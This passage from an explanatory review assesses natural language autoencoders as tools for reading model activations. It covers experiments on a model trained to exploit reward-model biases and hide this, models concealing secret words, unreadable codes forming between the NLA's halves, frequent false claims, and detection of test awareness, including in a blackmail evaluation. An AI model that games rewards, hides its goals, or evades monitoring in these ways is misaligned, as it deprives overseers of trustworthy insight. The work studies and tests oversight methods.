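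NLAs also helped an AI agent audit a model. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. The agent had to find the common cause of these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

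That is a real improvement, but the agent still failed more than four times out of five. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the altered model, so it contained information about the invented study before it received any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out the target's hidden knowledge, but some of that knowledge could have come from the verbalizer.

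Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave an NLA the difference between each altered model's activations and the original's. For most of the models, the resulting text revealed the word.

### Testing for hidden codes

The two halves of an NLA train together, so they could develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the explanations to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but those changes also delete information.

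In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score here measures how well the reconstruction's direction matches the activation's, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words | 0.72 | 85% |
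| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

These results are strong evidence against a code based on spelling, punctuation or exact wording, but weaker evidence against one in which ordinary words have the wrong meanings. If the verbalizer always wrote "market" when the activation encoded "forest", a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention a market, and the reconstructor could still recover the activation for "forest".

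Dingeto found codes of this kind in small transformers trained on invented stories with a fixed template. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description was "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", and the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing the false words "market" and "mirror" lowered the score noticeably, but changing the true word "Mia" barely affected it. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

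A second reconstructor, trained without seeing this verbalizer's texts, exposed the problem. With it, the share of claims that affected the reconstructions fell from 53–89% to 8–23% where codes had formed, while true claims kept their influence. The stories had only a dozen places and a dozen objects, which probably made a code easy to invent. Dingeto didn't find that the Qwen2.5-7B NLA relied on codes, and attributes its high scores to the general gist of the text.

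### How often the claims are false

Claims about the text the model is reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the explanations for Opus 4.6 with the original passages. Roughly 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the topic. One explanation for a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

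Claims that appeared in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Both patterns help a little, but the second is too noisy to verify individual claims. The researchers recommend reading explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

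Lek and colleagues found even higher error rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. This standard is strict, since a correct guess about what comes next would also count as unsupported. But some claims were invented, as when a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell and the explanation contained three other names.

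An explanation can evidently be wrong in most of its details and still narrow down what the text was about. Given only one of these same explanations and a question, another language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. It also answered questions about topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, to test which ones the reconstruction depended on. Replacing them made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims in the Qwen2.5-7B explanations. The test misses a lot, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A very rough correction for this still leaves the figure below 10%.

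One reason may be that the activation doesn't contain the details. Simple probes on a single activation were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. Yet for the warm start, Claude is prompted to be specific and include examples from the text, so the verbalizer learns to write many details and probably makes them up when they're missing from the activation.

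Training doesn't seem to make false claims rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to, because true claims help the reconstructor more, but the rate stayed roughly flat. In Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models, the rate rose as FVE improved. FVE correlated with a combined index of unsupported claims and bad writing at 0.78 to 0.96. The results could differ because the open models were probably much smaller than Claude, or because the two groups judged claims differently.

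### Starting from false descriptions

A replication that Lek and colleagues cite tested how much the results depend on Claude's initial summaries. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B but changed what Claude wrote for the warm start.

They first added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 steps, presumably because explanations were limited to 150 tokens and the sentence wasted some of them. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the text of the summaries, mentions of the city fell to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. So training does remove material unrelated to the activation.

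In the most important experiment, Claude had to identify what a model would probably use to predict the next word, then write something related but false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Once the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each claim in their explanations of 1,000 new passages from 0 (false) to 1 (true of the passage). The table gives the average score, which the researchers call plausibility, as a percentage.

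| Initial summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausibility after warm start | Final plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The normal NLA's claims were about ten times as plausible as the false one's, but FVE alone would have given little reason to prefer it, because the two ended up almost equally good at reconstruction. Training improved the false version very slightly and made the normal version considerably worse.

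The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that the reconstruction depends almost entirely on a few true words. Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and earlier work had found that removing the snippet about the final token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two snippets had almost no effect. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the last part of each summary, it reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps.

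In the second explanation, the false statements carry information. If the verbalizer tends to describe exercise routines as books about exercise, the reconstructor can learn to map "book about exercise" back to an exercise routine. This would be a milder form of the code in Dingeto's stories.

The first explanation has more direct support and fits Dingeto's finding that few specific claims affect the reconstruction. But the second remains possible, because the final snippets usually combined a correct quotation with false statements about it. One way to distinguish between them would be to give the false version's explanations to the normal version's reconstructor. A high score would suggest that both versions rely on the same true words, and a low score that the false version had developed its own conventions.

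The experiment used one small and fairly old model and only 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's setup, so its plausibility figures shouldn't be applied to Claude. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. If anything, this strengthens the main result, because it shows that FVE fails to track accuracy both within a model and between models.

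### What reconstruction can certify

The reconstructor's only input is the text, so a good reconstruction proves that the text contains information about the activation. The reconstruction error can be used to calculate a lower bound on the amount. But as with the unrestricted mappings in the previous section, a large enough network can recover that information from statements that don't describe what the target is doing.

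*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies the right activation, not whether the text explains it. Suppose an explanation contains two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second could be missing or wrong with little effect on the reconstruction score. If the second claim does raise the score, it does so by moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the claim is true.

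The deletion experiment fits this argument, because false claims related to the passage helped the reconstructor more than unrelated false claims did. The experiment included only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about whether the reconstructor can detect false claims about the model's reasoning.

The score can also ignore information that is true and useful. For activations of length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the smallest possible average error for a given text is

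2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that the text could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The word "horizontal" eliminates half the possibilities, which is worth one bit. But left and right cancel out, so μ is zero and the smallest error is 2, the same as with no text at all. The verbalizer earns nothing for writing the word.

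Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points partly up and partly right, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out the upward direction. On the three open models, Flow-NLA's explanations were about equally useful, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues say the new objective doesn't guarantee true claims.

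Dingeto proposes training the target model instead, so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. This eliminated the codes in the invented stories. In a language model with 160 million parameters, it raised the share of the verbalizer's stated words that were true from 6% to about 45%. The method only covers facts chosen in advance, and it can't help with a model that has finished training.

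### Claims about what a model believes

Researchers most want to use NLAs to find out what a model has not said, such as whether it suspects during a safety test that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had allowed the company to train on.

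No one can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change it. The NLA's descriptions mentioned it more often when they steered the model toward awareness of testing, and less often when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic also generally reduced these mentions. However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers examined only 50 tokens of each long response.

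These experiments show that the NLA responds to something that differs between tests and real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this could be the prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's format, both of which all the manipulations would also have changed. A model's activations can represent that a question looks like an exam question without representing that someone is testing the model.

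The same work similarly argues that the edit in the steering experiment with rewards may act much like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the change in behaviour shows that the altered activation affects the choice of number, but not whether the activation is a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions.

This also limits how far researchers can follow the advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and check them by other means. They could confirm the NLA's explanation of why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because they found faulty training examples in which only the prompt had been translated, but a hidden goal in a production model may leave no such record.

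### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

An explanation can be tested without reconstruction by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of such tests built from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour, edited the prompt in several ways, and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 responses to each version.

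In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses. The original names had apparently caused the misreading.

The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Some agents could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

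None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for both target models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, and for predictors from three companies. Hours of automated tuning made no difference. The agents used the tools' output, but the cases where it helped were offset by cases where it misled them.

The NLA usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but it explicitly said that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases where an edit changed the behaviour. This may be a limit of the activations themselves, which record what is present at one point in the computation, and finding the causal connection may require the weights.

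The auditing task had a better result. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as reward-model bias in a request for a recipe. An agent can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. The secret words in Blasi Núñez and colleagues' experiment are another example of such a concept. The cause of an ordinary mistake, however, is usually already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

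Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four of the case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the Russian replies and the planned rhyme. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, without any information about the activations. An NLA may still help researchers choose between plausible guesses, but these cases don't show that it found causes nobody would otherwise have considered.

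Their test has limits too. It covers only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, and anyone with access to the model could just run the edited prompt. For a question such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour, there may be no edit that removes the suspicion and leaves everything else the same. The agents also couldn't use NLAs to steer the model, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got some of their best evidence. No one knows how high a perfect predictor could score, since some effects may be impossible to foresee.
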